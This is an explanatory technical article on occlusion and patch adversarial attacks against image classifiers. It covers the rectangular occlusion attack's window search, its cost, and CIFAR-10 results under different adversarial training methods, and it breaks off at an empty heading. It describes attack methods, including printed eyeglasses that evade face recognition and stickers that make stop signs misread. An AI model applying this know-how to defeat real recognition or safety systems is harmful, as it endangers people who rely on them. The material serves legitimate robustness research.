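# Occlusion attacks on image classifiers: window search, window size and the effect of adversarial training

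## What an occlusion attack is and why norm bounds do not cover it

An occlusion attack makes an image classifier err by overwriting a small part of the picture. The attacker picks a region, usually a rectangle, and fills it with colours computed to mislead the classifier, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The result is a kind of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes spread over the whole picture and too faint for a person to notice. An occlusion is easy to see, and its physical counterparts are stickers, printed spectacle frames and patches. The best-known defences train classifiers against faint changes and do not guarantee protection against a visible patch.

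### Classifiers, gradients and training

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image's pixel values x and returns a score for each possible label, such as "frog" or "truck". It predicts the label with the highest score. The scores also depend on the classifier's parameters θ, a large set of numbers. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to y, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

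Natural training adjusts θ in many small steps until the average loss on unmodified images is low. The same calculus gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which is the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value when θ is held fixed. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute this gradient to find which pixel changes raise the loss fastest.

Adversarial training brings the attack into the training loop. At each step the trainer first alters the images to raise the loss, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

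$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker can make, and whoever trains the classifier has to choose S.

### Norm-bounded attacks

Nearly all of this work defines S with a norm, a rule that turns a change δ into a single number for its size. Three norms matter here:

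- L-infinity, the largest change to any one value: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean length: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
- L0, the number of entries that change at all (strictly speaking this is not a norm, though the name has stuck)

A norm-bounded attack may touch every pixel but must keep the total below a limit ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

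On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 in L-infinity. It appears in some papers as 8, on the scale from 0 to 255, and in others as 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1. A person can see almost no difference when pixels change by that much.

The standard way to search for such a δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). For the L-infinity norm, one step is

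$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker moves every value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π clips the result back into the allowed set. The attacker uses the gradient's sign because, when every value has the same small limit, moving each one by the full limit in the direction of that sign raises the loss fastest. For L2, the attacker steps along the gradient, scaled to length one.

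Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD attacks at ε = 8 and then tested it against twenty-step ones. It classified 87.3 per cent of clean images and 45.8 per cent of attacked images correctly. The same architecture with natural training classified 95.2 per cent of clean images correctly, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

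That price is the subject of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into the natural error and a "boundary error", which counts the images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a different answer. Their training method, TRADES, minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

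The first term fits the model to the clean images. The second penalises any change in the scores when the image changes slightly, whatever the true label. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 26.5 to 50.6 per cent and reduced its clean accuracy from 91.3 to 81.7 per cent. With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.6 per cent accuracy under a twenty-step attack, compared with 47.0 per cent for Mądry's model.

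### Replacing a window

An occlusion attack needs a different S. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, described it with a mask m, an array the size of the image that holds 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and d holds the new pixel values. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives. Where m is 1 it disappears and d takes its place. For a square window w pixels on a side, the attacker solves

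$$\max_{m \in M_w,\; d \in [0,1]^n} L\big(\theta, (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d,\; y\big)$$

Here M_w contains one mask for every position at which the window fits inside the picture, and n is the number of colour values.

The attacker can change only the pixels inside a single rectangular window of a set size, but can place the window anywhere and give those pixels any values between 0 and 1. The attack is therefore "unbounded" only within that range. Hayes uses the same threat model in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*. The limit on values matters. Karmon and colleagues ran some of their attacks with values beyond the range that an image file can hold, and these succeeded more often than the attacks they clipped to [0, 1] after every step.

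Some local attacks are not occlusions. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) also uses a mask, but to make the change harder to see, it adds noise to the pixels underneath instead of replacing them.

### The two sets in numbers

A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels and three colour channels, so it has 3,072 values. The usual L-infinity limit lets each value change by at most 8/255, so the L2 length of the whole change is at most 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A 5 by 5 window holds 75 values. If each changes by the full distance from 0 to 1, the L2 length is √75, or about 8.66.

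| Change | Pixels altered | Share of image | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value | 1,024 | 100% | 1.7 |
| 5 × 5 window | 25 | 2.4% | 8.7 |
| 7 × 7 window | 49 | 4.8% | 12.1 |
| 9 × 9 window | 81 | 7.9% | 15.6 |
| 11 × 11 window | 121 | 11.8% | 19.1 |

The window figures are maxima, which the attacker reaches only where the original values are 0 or 1. But any value can move by at least 0.5, towards whichever end is further away, so the attacker can always make a change of length 4.3 in a 5 by 5 window. Even flipping a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, about the most that the L-infinity limit allows over the entire picture.

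### Why a guarantee does not carry over

Mądry and colleagues were explicit that a low value of the inner maximum guarantees safety against the changes in S. For images outside S it guarantees nothing. One could take a classifier that is perfect on every image within 8/255 of the test set, reassign its answers on windowed images further away, and leave the guarantee intact. (In practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so adversarial training does not strictly prove safety even inside S.)

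Enlarging the norm ball until it contains the windows does not help either. A window can change a value from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity ball would need ε = 1, which includes every possible image. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The classifier must give all these grey pictures the same answer, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. An L2 ball works somewhat better, but the radius of 8.7 needed to cover every 5 by 5 window also allows a change of about 40/255 to all 3,072 values, five times the usual L-infinity limit.

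Training against one set of perturbations might still help against another by luck, or because the two kinds of robustness rest on the same features. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that the two kinds can also conflict. In their toy problem, an input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands tiny changes to every feature, which are bounded in L-infinity, but fails if an attacker changes the strong feature by 2. That concentrated change is bounded in L1, the sum of the absolute changes. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands it but fails when all of them shift slightly. They showed that no classifier for this problem can average below 50 per cent error over the two kinds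 of attack.

An L1 attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget on one feature is close to an attacker with a one-pixel window, so the example is relevant to occlusion. But it is a toy example, and the authors cautioned that such distributions are far simpler than real images. Results on real data are mixed. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that robustness to one type of change sometimes hurts robustness to another. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021), CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on several norms together did noticeably better than single-norm ones against attacks that are not defined by a norm. How well a norm-trained classifier resists a window attack therefore has to be measured.

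The L0 norm comes closest to describing an occlusion, since it too limits how many pixels change but not by how much. An L0 attacker can scatter the pixels, though, so the two attacks are the same only when a single pixel changes. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, noted that a rectangle adds a contiguity constraint, which suits physical objects such as stickers. With that constraint, a 5 by 5 window has only 784 possible positions in a 32 by 32 image, whereas there are roughly 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 pixels without it. Each window is one of those choices, so a proof of safety against any 25 changed pixels would cover every 5 by 5 window, but a proof for the windows would not cover scattered pixels.

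### Eyeglasses, stickers and a printed patch

Three physical attacks gave researchers reason to study occlusion. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames that covered about 6.5 per cent of a 224 by 224 face image. The researchers used gradient descent over a set of photographs of the wearer to choose the frames' colours, with extra terms that favoured smooth patterns and printable inks. Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print. Each escaped recognition in at least 80 per cent of images, although one needed larger frames against one of the networks.

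The same experiments show why faint noise works poorly in a physical attack. When Sharif and colleagues let the attack alter the whole face digitally, it needed an average change of only 1.7 intensity levels per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would hide such a small change. *Face De-Identification*, a 2026 survey, credits the frames with founding the field of physical attacks on face recognition, but notes that flat accessories of this kind work less well against commercial systems.

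In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked road sign classifiers. They changed only the sign's surface, because an attacker cannot control the scenery behind it, and used a mask to make the change look like graffiti. To find the sign's vulnerable areas, they first optimised over the whole surface with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a classifier to label it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every stationary test image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. Their method penalises the norm of the change as one term in the objective, but sets no fixed limit on it.

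The third attack comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). They optimised one patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that anyone could print it and put it in any scene. Placing the patch on a table beside a banana changed a classifier's output from "banana" with 97 per cent confidence to "toaster" with 99 per cent. Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small perturbations was not enough.

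Wu and colleagues represented these cases with a single attack, the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), which picks a window's position and then optimises the pixels inside it. They acknowledged that the rectangle is an abstraction. Spectacle frames are not rectangular, and the wearer cannot move them to the part of the face where they would most mislead the classifier.

### Whether the label is still visible

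An attack is a fair test of a classifier only if the altered image still deserves its original label. Noise of 8/255 easily meets that condition. A window may not, because it destroys whatever lies beneath it and can cover a much larger share of the object than of the image. Suppose a bird fills a 16 by 16 area of a CIFAR-10 image. A 5 by 5 window can hide at most a tenth of the bird, but an 11 by 11 window can hide 47 per cent of it, including the head. The attacker also places the window where it raises the loss most, which may well be over the part of the bird that a person would need to see to identify it.

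Karmon and colleagues placed their patches near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the main object. The patches took up about 2 per cent of a 299 by 299 image. Those with valid pixel values, tested in the bottom right corner, still changed a standard network's original answer in 78.9 per cent of attempts, so a window does not have to hide the object to succeed. However, an attacker who can choose any position need not stay in the corner, and a small image has little space in its corners for a window that avoids the object.

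The contents of the window can also make the correct label ambiguous. Some of Karmon's patches developed fur and eyes and looked like a small version of the target class, and a picture of a table with both a banana and something like a toaster on it has no single correct label. This resemblance cannot fully explain the errors, since Brown and colleagues found that a picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, fooled classifiers far less often than the patch did. It is harder to rule out errors caused by the window hiding the object. A person might also make some of the errors under an 11 by 11 window, and testing this would require asking people to name the occluded pictures.

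## How the rectangular occlusion attack finds and fills its window

An occlusion attacker must choose where to place the window and what colours to fill it with. These choices depend on each other, because colours that mislead the classifier over a frog's head may do nothing over its foot, and a different set of colours may work best somewhere else. The rectangular occlusion attack (ROA) chooses the position first, using a plain grey rectangle as a stand-in, and then computes the colours.

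Wu and colleagues designed ROA as a training attack for their defence, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), so it had to be fast enough to run on every training image. They made it untargeted (any wrong label counts as a success) because a defender does not know in advance which wrong label an attacker will want.

### PGD at every position

The most direct attack places the window at every possible position, runs PGD on the pixels inside it each time, and keeps the result with the highest loss. A window w pixels wide and h pixels high has (N − w + 1)(N − h + 1) possible positions in an N by N image. A 7 by 7 window in a 32 by 32 image has 26 × 26 = 676. With 30 PGD steps at each position, the attacker computes 20,280 gradients per image.

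Larger images require far more computation. Wu and colleagues also worked with 224 by 224 photographs of faces, where a 70 by 70 window has 24,025 possible positions. Taking fifty steps at each position requires about 1.2 million gradient computations per photograph. DOA made five passes through a training set of 3,178 photographs, so training against this version of the attack would have taken about 19 billion gradient computations.

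### Exhaustive search with a grey rectangle

ROA runs PGD at one position only. To find it, the attacker slides a uniform grey rectangle across the image and measures how much it raises the classifier's loss at each position. The grey has the value 127.5 in all three colour channels, the midpoint of the scale from 0 to 255. The rectangle moves S pixels at a time, where S is the stride. Wu and colleagues used S = 2 for road signs and S = 5 for faces.

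**Exhaustive search**

1. For every j and k from 0 to N/S − 1, place the grey rectangle on a fresh copy of the image with its top-left corner at pixel (jS, kS).
2. Run the classifier on each copy and compute the loss for the true label.
3. Return the corner that gave the highest loss.

The search tries every position on the grid, but no others, and tests each one only with a grey window. It needs no gradients, only one forward pass (one run of the classifier from pixels to scores) per position.

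On a 32 by 32 image with S = 2, the loop visits 16 × 16 = 256 corners. A 7 by 7 window fits at only 13 × 13 = 169 of them, because its corner must be at pixel 25 or earlier in each direction, counting from 0. On a face image with S = 5, the loop visits 44 × 44 = 1,936 corners, and a 70 by 70 window fits at 961 of them.

The published algorithm has no rule for corner positions where the window would extend past the edge of the image. An implementation could skip them, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) did in a large survey of patch positions. It could also clip the window at the edge, which leaves a window of only 2 by 2 pixels at the last corner of the 32 by 32 grid. Clipping gives the attacker no extra power, because every clipped window lies inside a full window that fits, and the attacker could leave the rest of that full window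 unchanged. But it wastes forward passes on weak positions, up to half of them for the 70 by 70 window.

### Shortlisting positions by gradient

Hundreds of forward passes per image still make training slow. The second search computes the input gradient for all pixels at once and uses it to discard most positions before testing any.

**Gradient-guided search**

1. Compute the gradient of the loss once, on the unmodified image.
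2. For every corner on the same grid, compute a sensitivity score, the sum of the squared gradient values inside the window W(j, k):

$$s(j,k) = \sum_{i \in W(j,k)} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

3. Keep the C corners with the highest scores.
4. Place the grey rectangle at each of those C corners, run the classifier, and return the corner that gave the highest loss.

Wu and colleagues set C to 10 for road signs and 30 for faces. Scoring the corners takes only additions, which require almost no computation compared with running the network.

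The score has a simple justification. For a small change δ inside the window, the loss rises by approximately the sum of each gradient value times the change to that pixel value. If the L2 length of δ may be at most r, the largest possible rise is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \; \sum_{i \in W} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i = r\sqrt{s}$$

so the window with the highest score is the one where a small change of fixed length can do most damage.

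ROA, however, limits each value separately rather than limiting the L2 length. If every value may move by ε, the largest rise is ε times the sum of the *absolute* gradient values. The squared and absolute sums can rank windows differently. Suppose one window has a single gradient value of 3, another has four values of 1, and all their other values are zero. The squared sum ranks the first window higher, by 9 to 4, but the absolute sum ranks the second higher, by 4 to 3. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes a simplified version of the attack on CIFAR-10 that uses the absolute sum for its shortlist, which suits the limit on each value better.

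Both searches end with the same grey-rectangle test, so their results can differ only when the shortlist leaves out the corner that the exhaustive search picks.

### What the searches cost

The table gives the work for one image, using a square window in both cases.

| | Road sign, 32 × 32 | Face, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 7 × 7 | 70 × 70 |
| Possible positions | 676 | 24,025 |
| PGD at every position | 20,280 gradients (30 steps each) | 1,201,250 gradients (50 steps each) |
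| Exhaustive search | up to 256 forward passes | up to 1,936 forward passes |
| Gradient-guided search | 1 gradient and 10 forward passes | 1 gradient and 30 forward passes |
| Filling the chosen window | 30 gradients | 50 gradients |

A gradient takes more computation than a forward pass because it requires running the network forwards and then working back through it. If one gradient counts as three forward passes, the guided search takes the equivalent of 13 forward passes on a road sign and the exhaustive search takes 256, about 20 times as many. For faces, the exhaustive search takes nearly 60 times as many.

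The guided version saves a smaller share of the computation over the whole attack than in the search alone, because both versions then run the same PGD. On a road sign, 30 PGD steps add 90 units to each, for totals of 103 with the guided version and 346 with the other. On a face with 50 steps, the totals are 183 and 2,086. The guided version therefore needs about a third of the computation on small images and an eleventh on large ones. This matters a good deal in training, where the attack runs on every image in every pass through the data, and less in testing, where each image needs to be attacked only once.

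*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* describes using a complete grid search for testing and the gradient shortlist for training, because the grid search took 900 forward passes per image.

### Filling the window

Once ROA has a position, it fixes the mask m for that window and runs L-infinity PGD with the mask in the update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, m \odot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

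Multiplying by m cancels every change outside the window. The gradient still depends on the whole image, so the attack computes colours specific to that image and the window's position.

Wu and colleagues used four combinations of step count and step size, trading many small steps against a few large ones.

| PGD steps | Step size α (0–255 scale) | Furthest a value can move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 224 |
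| 20 | 16 | 320 |
| 30 | 8 | 240 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 |

The last column is the product of the other two, before clipping. With 30 steps, each step moves each value by 8, the entire budget of the usual norm-bounded attack on CIFAR-10. The face experiments used 30 or 50 steps. Wu and colleagues released a face model trained with the exhaustive search, a 70 by 70 window and 50 steps of size 4.

#### The bound inside an "unbounded" attack

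PGD needs a limit ε for its projection, and the paper gives two values. Wu and colleagues gave ε = 255 as an example when defining the attack, and noted that it effectively allows arbitrary noise. This limit has no effect because no pixel value can change by more than 255 without leaving the valid range. The description of their released code also gives 255, but in the training experiments they set ε to 255/2, or 127.5.

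The paper does not specify whether PGD's limit of 127.5 applies to changes from the grey rectangle or from the original pixels. If it applies to changes from the grey rectangle, it does not restrict the attacker, because the grey is 127.5 and every value from 0 to 255 is within reach. If it applies to changes from the original pixels, it can rule out half the range. A white pixel in a stop sign's lettering could become mid-grey but not black, while a mid-grey pixel could still take any value.

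The number of steps also limits how far the attack can change a pixel. If the pixel starts black, 50 steps of size 4 can raise it to at most 200, so the attack could not turn it white even with ε = 255. If it starts grey, all four combinations can reach black or white.

An attack can therefore be "unbounded" by definition even though some of its runs cannot reach every valid colour. A test that measures ε = 127.5 from the original pixels covers only part of what the definition allows, so its result is less informative about an attacker with a sticker, who can cover white with black.

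### An example with three pixels

A tiny invented classifier shows how the two searches can choose different positions, and how both can be wrong. The image has three pixels, a, b and c, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the window covers one pixel. There are two labels. The classifier's margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the other, is

$$M = 2\min\big(1, \max(0,\,4a-2)\big) + 4b - 4c^3 - 0.9$$

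The classifier is correct when the margin M is positive. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), which rises as M falls, so the attacker tries to make M as low as possible.

The image has pixel values a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, which give M = 3. Pixel a strongly supports the correct label, but its term is constant above 0.75. Pixel b supports the label in proportion to its brightness. Pixel c counts against the label, much more so when it is bright.

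| Window over | Squared gradient of M | M with grey (0.5) | Lowest M with any content |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| b | 16 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 9 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

(The gradient of the loss is the gradient of M times a factor that is the same for all three pixels, so the ranking is the same.)

The exhaustive search tests grey at all three positions and picks a, where the margin falls furthest. No content at a can lower the margin below 1, so the attack fails. The guided search with C = 2 shortlists b and c, tests both with grey, and picks b. PGD then turns b black and lowers the margin to 0.6, so this attack also fails but comes closer than the exhaustive one.

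The successful window is at c, where white content lowers the margin to −0.5 and makes the classifier wrong. Neither search picks this window. Pixel c is already mid-grey, so covering it with grey changes nothing. Running PGD at every position would have found the window, because the gradient at c points towards white all the way from mid-grey to white.

### What the grey rectangle misses

A window can harm a classifier by hiding evidence for the right label or by adding evidence for a wrong one. A grey window mostly tests the effect of hiding evidence. In the examples Wu and colleagues published, the attack on faces covered the eyes and the upper lip, which they noted also made the faces harder for people to recognise. These are sensible places to hide evidence, but not necessarily the best places to add it. The patches that Karmon and colleagues put in the corner of a photograph usually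 changed the classifier's answer, even though they covered little or none of the main object. A grey square in the same corner would probably have had little effect.

Kimhi and colleagues provide some evidence on how well "cover the object" works as a rule for placing a patch. They pasted ready-made adversarial patches, with fixed content, at positions two pixels apart across photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard network, without adversarial training. They also tested a rule that places the patch where a second network, trained to outline objects, detects an object with the highest confidence.

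| Placement of the "plate" patch | 50 × 50 patch | 25 × 25 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four preset positions near the centre | 32% | 15% |
| Random | 39% | 19% |
| Over the most confident part of the object | 46% | 21% |
| Any position on the grid that works | 84% | 79% |

The figures are the shares of correctly classified images that the network got wrong because of the patch. Covering the object worked modestly better than random placement, but both worked much less well than trying every position. For the smaller patch, covering the object succeeded in 21 per cent of images, although a successful position existed in 79 per cent. Kimhi and colleagues also published an example in which most of the worst positions lay on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable.

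These numbers don't test ROA, whose grey rectangle measures the effect on the attacked classifier directly and so should be a better guide than an outline from a different network. The survey also ran only 110 million placements, while its full plan implies about 19 billion, and discarded edge positions can't explain so large a drop. But the gap in the results is wide enough to show that a reasonable guess about position can miss most of the positions that work.

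Some later attacks keep the grey test, and others replace it. *InfraQR* (2026), which attacks models that interpret infrared images, uses a constant grey probe because it does not favour any particular pattern, and tests it only at positions along a boundary. *InfraPatch* (2026), which attacks similar models, instead optimises the real content for ten steps at each of five random positions. If none succeeds, it continues from the most promising one for up to 290 more steps, so the worst case is 340 gradient updates per image. This measures the effect of what the window adds as well as what it hides, but five random positions are a very small sample. The attack in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) moves the patch while optimising its content, so the position does not have to be fixed in advance.

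### What the stride and the gradient miss

The stride is probably the least serious of the shortcuts, because a skipped window usually hides nearly the same things as a tested neighbour. With S = 2, every 7 by 7 window that fits in the image is within one pixel of a tested one in each direction, so the two share at least 36 of their 49 pixels. With S = 5 and a 70 by 70 window, the overlap away from the edges is at least 94 per cent. Still, with S = 2 the search tests only a quarter of the possible 7 by 7 windows, so it can miss the successful ones on an image where only a few exact positions work.

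The gradient shortlist is riskier because a gradient describes the effect of slight pixel changes. Replacing a pixel with grey can change it by half the range, and PGD may then push it to the far end. In the example, the classifier relies heavily on pixel a, but a slight change to it has no effect, so its gradient is zero and the shortlist drops it. Real networks also have flat regions, because many of their internal units give a constant output over part of their input range.

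The score also does not account for which direction a pixel can move. If brightening a pixel would raise the loss but the pixel is already white, the attacker cannot use its large gradient, yet the squared gradient still counts in full toward the score. The attacker could correct for this with very little extra computation by multiplying each gradient value by the distance the pixel can still move in the direction that raises the loss.

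A larger C reduces the risk, and once C equals the number of corners on the grid, the guided search is the same as the exhaustive one. For any smaller C, the exhaustive search finds a grey rectangle at least as damaging as the one the guided search finds. After PGD fills the window, the guided search's rectangle can be the more damaging one, as it was in the example, because a worse position for grey can be a better position for the final colours. How often this happens on real classifiers has to be measured.

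### Why the result is an upper bound

For a given window size, the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every position and every content. ROA tests one position and one content per image. Let A(x) be the set of all images that the attacker could make from x, and let x̂ be the one that ROA produces. Since x̂ belongs to A(x), a classifier that is right on all of A(x) must be right on x̂, but the reverse does not follow. Averaged over the test set,

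$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under ROA}$$

When the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA) fools a classifier, it produces an image that anyone can use to confirm the error. If the classifier still answers correctly, there may be an occlusion that would fool it but that ROA did not find.

The exhaustive search does not change this, since it exhausts the grid and not the set A(x). A 7 by 7 window holds 147 colour values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10³⁵⁴ possible contents at each position. PGD follows a single path of 30 or so steps through them. Even PGD at every position would therefore give only an upper bound, though a lower and better one. With the same settings, the losses always come in this order:

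$$L(\text{ROA}) \;\le\; L(\text{PGD at every position}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in A(x)} L(x')$$

The first step holds because the slower attack also tries the position that ROA chose. The second holds because PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss, where every small change lowers the loss even though a distant combination of colours would raise it. PGD can also fail because the gradients are misleading. Misleading gradients affect both versions of ROA when they fill the window, and also affect the guided version when it chooses the window's position.

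A search over positions gives an exact answer in one case, when the attacker's content is fixed in advance. Each position then yields a single image, and the classifier can be run on all of them. The 900 forward passes in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* are a complete search of this kind. The result is exact for that content but does not show what an attacker could do by choosing the content freely.

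The attack can also fail because it maximizes the loss, while the attacker needs a wrong label. With more than two classes, the image with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 on one windowed image and spreads the rest evenly over nine other labels. The loss is 1.20, but the classification is still correct. On another windowed image, it gives the correct label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.50, so the classification is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss would keep the first and report a failure.

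This affects comparisons between classifiers as well as individual scores. If one classifier keeps 70 per cent accuracy under ROA and another keeps 60, the first may be more robust, or ROA may be worse at finding windows that fool it. An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Running both position searches is useful because each can succeed on images where the other fails. A stronger test would run PGD at all ten shortlisted positions instead of one. This would take about 300 gradients per road sign, compared with the 20,280 needed to cover every position.

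## Window size and training method on CIFAR-10

In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) ran both versions of ROA on the same five CIFAR-10 classifiers, with square windows of 5, 7, 9 and 11 pixels a side. Their results indicate how much the gradient shortlist misses. The two best-known methods of training against faint noise hardly help against a window, and under the guided search alone they seem to do harm.

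### The five classifiers

One of the five classifiers was trained naturally. The other four were trained adversarially against changes of at most 8/255 per value, so none of the five was trained on adversarial windows. Each of the four used a different method: Mądry's method, TRADES, or one of two newer methods, Feature Scattering and Stylized Adversarial Training (SAT).

Feature Scattering is the work of Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. They wanted to avoid "label leaking": noise computed from the true label can carry a trace of that label, and a network can learn to read the trace instead of the picture. Feature Scattering therefore computes its noise without labels, and for a whole batch of images at once. It pushes the altered batch as far as possible from the clean batch, measured by

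$$D = \min_{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{ij}\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(f(x_i),\, f(x'_j)\big)\Big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's output before scores are converted to probabilities, and T_ij is the extent to which clean image i is paired with altered image j. The minimum is taken over all ways of pairing the two batches, and its value is the optimal transport distance. The attack takes one step of the full 8/255 from a random start. The network then trains on the altered images with their true labels, softened so that the target probability is always below 1.

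SAT is Naseer and colleagues' own method. For each training image x it picks a random target image x_t from another class, and takes one gradient step that makes x resemble the target:

$$\bar{x} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x(\alpha L_{\text{style}} + \gamma L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{ce}})\big)$$

The cross-entropy term L_ce pulls the prediction towards the target's label. The content term compares the two images' features at an inner layer of the network. The style term compares which features occur together, wherever they are in the picture. Training then minimises the cross-entropy on x̄ plus a margin penalty,

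$$\max\big(\|F(x)-F(\bar{x})\| - \|F(x)-F(x_t)\| + m,\; 0\big)$$

which vanishes only when the features F of x are closer to those of its altered copy than to those of the target, by at least m. Because the attack takes a single step, SAT needed 11.6 hours of training on one graphics processor, compared with 23.6 for Mądry's method and 29.4 for Feature Scattering.

The two newer methods, Feature Scattering and SAT, score well above TRADES against faint noise. Under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, the paper reports accuracies of 70.5 per cent for Feature Scattering and 80.7 for SAT, compared with 56.6 for TRADES and 0.0 for natural training.

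### Accuracy under both searches

The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

| Search and window | Natural | Mądry | TRADES | Feature Scattering | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Guided, 5×5 | 56.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 66.5 | 74.7 |
| Guided, 7×7 | 42.3 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 56.2 | 65.4 |
| Guided, 9×9 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 44.3 | 54.2 |
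| Guided, 11×11 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 32.6 | 42.6 |
| Exhaustive, 5×5 | 38.5 | 33.8 | 39.2 | 49.1 | 56.4 |
| Exhaustive, 7×7 | 21.0 | 23.7 | 28.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 |
| Exhaustive, 9×9 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 22.3 | 31.1 |
| Exhaustive, 11×11 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 23.1 |

Under the exhaustive search, the smallest window, which covers 2.4 per cent of the image, reduces the natural model's accuracy from 96.0 to 38.5 per cent. An 11 by 11 window reduces it to 2.4 per cent, well below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

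Under the guided search, natural training beats both Mądry's method and TRADES at every window size. Its lead over Mądry's method is 8.8 points at 5 by 5, 12.6 at 7 by 7, 11.9 at 9 by 9 and 6.0 at 11 by 11. Its lead over TRADES is slightly smaller, at 5.9 to 11.8 points. From this search alone, one would conclude that training against faint noise makes a classifier easier to fool with a window.

Under the exhaustive search, TRADES is now ahead of natural training at every size, by 0.7, 7.0, 0.2 and 0.8 points. Mądry's model is behind natural training at 5 by 5 and 9 by 9, and ahead at 7 by 7 and 11 by 11. Every score in the table is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The exhaustive search gives the tighter bound for all five models at all four sizes, so its ranking deserves more weight, but a stronger attack could reorder the models again.

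The one large gap between TRADES and natural training, 7.0 points at 7 by 7, depends on irregular scores. Under the exhaustive search, the four adversarially trained models lose 5 to 11 points when the window grows from 5 by 5 to 7 by 7, and another 16 to 20 when it grows to 9 by 9. The naturally trained model loses 17.5 points and then 12.4. The scores under the guided search have no such jump. If the TRADES score fell evenly between 5 and 9 pixels, it would be 24.0 at 7 by 7 instead of 28.0, and its lead would shrink to 3 points. Naseer and colleagues do not comment on the irregularity, which could be real or could come from a different search setting at that size.

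### What the guided search missed

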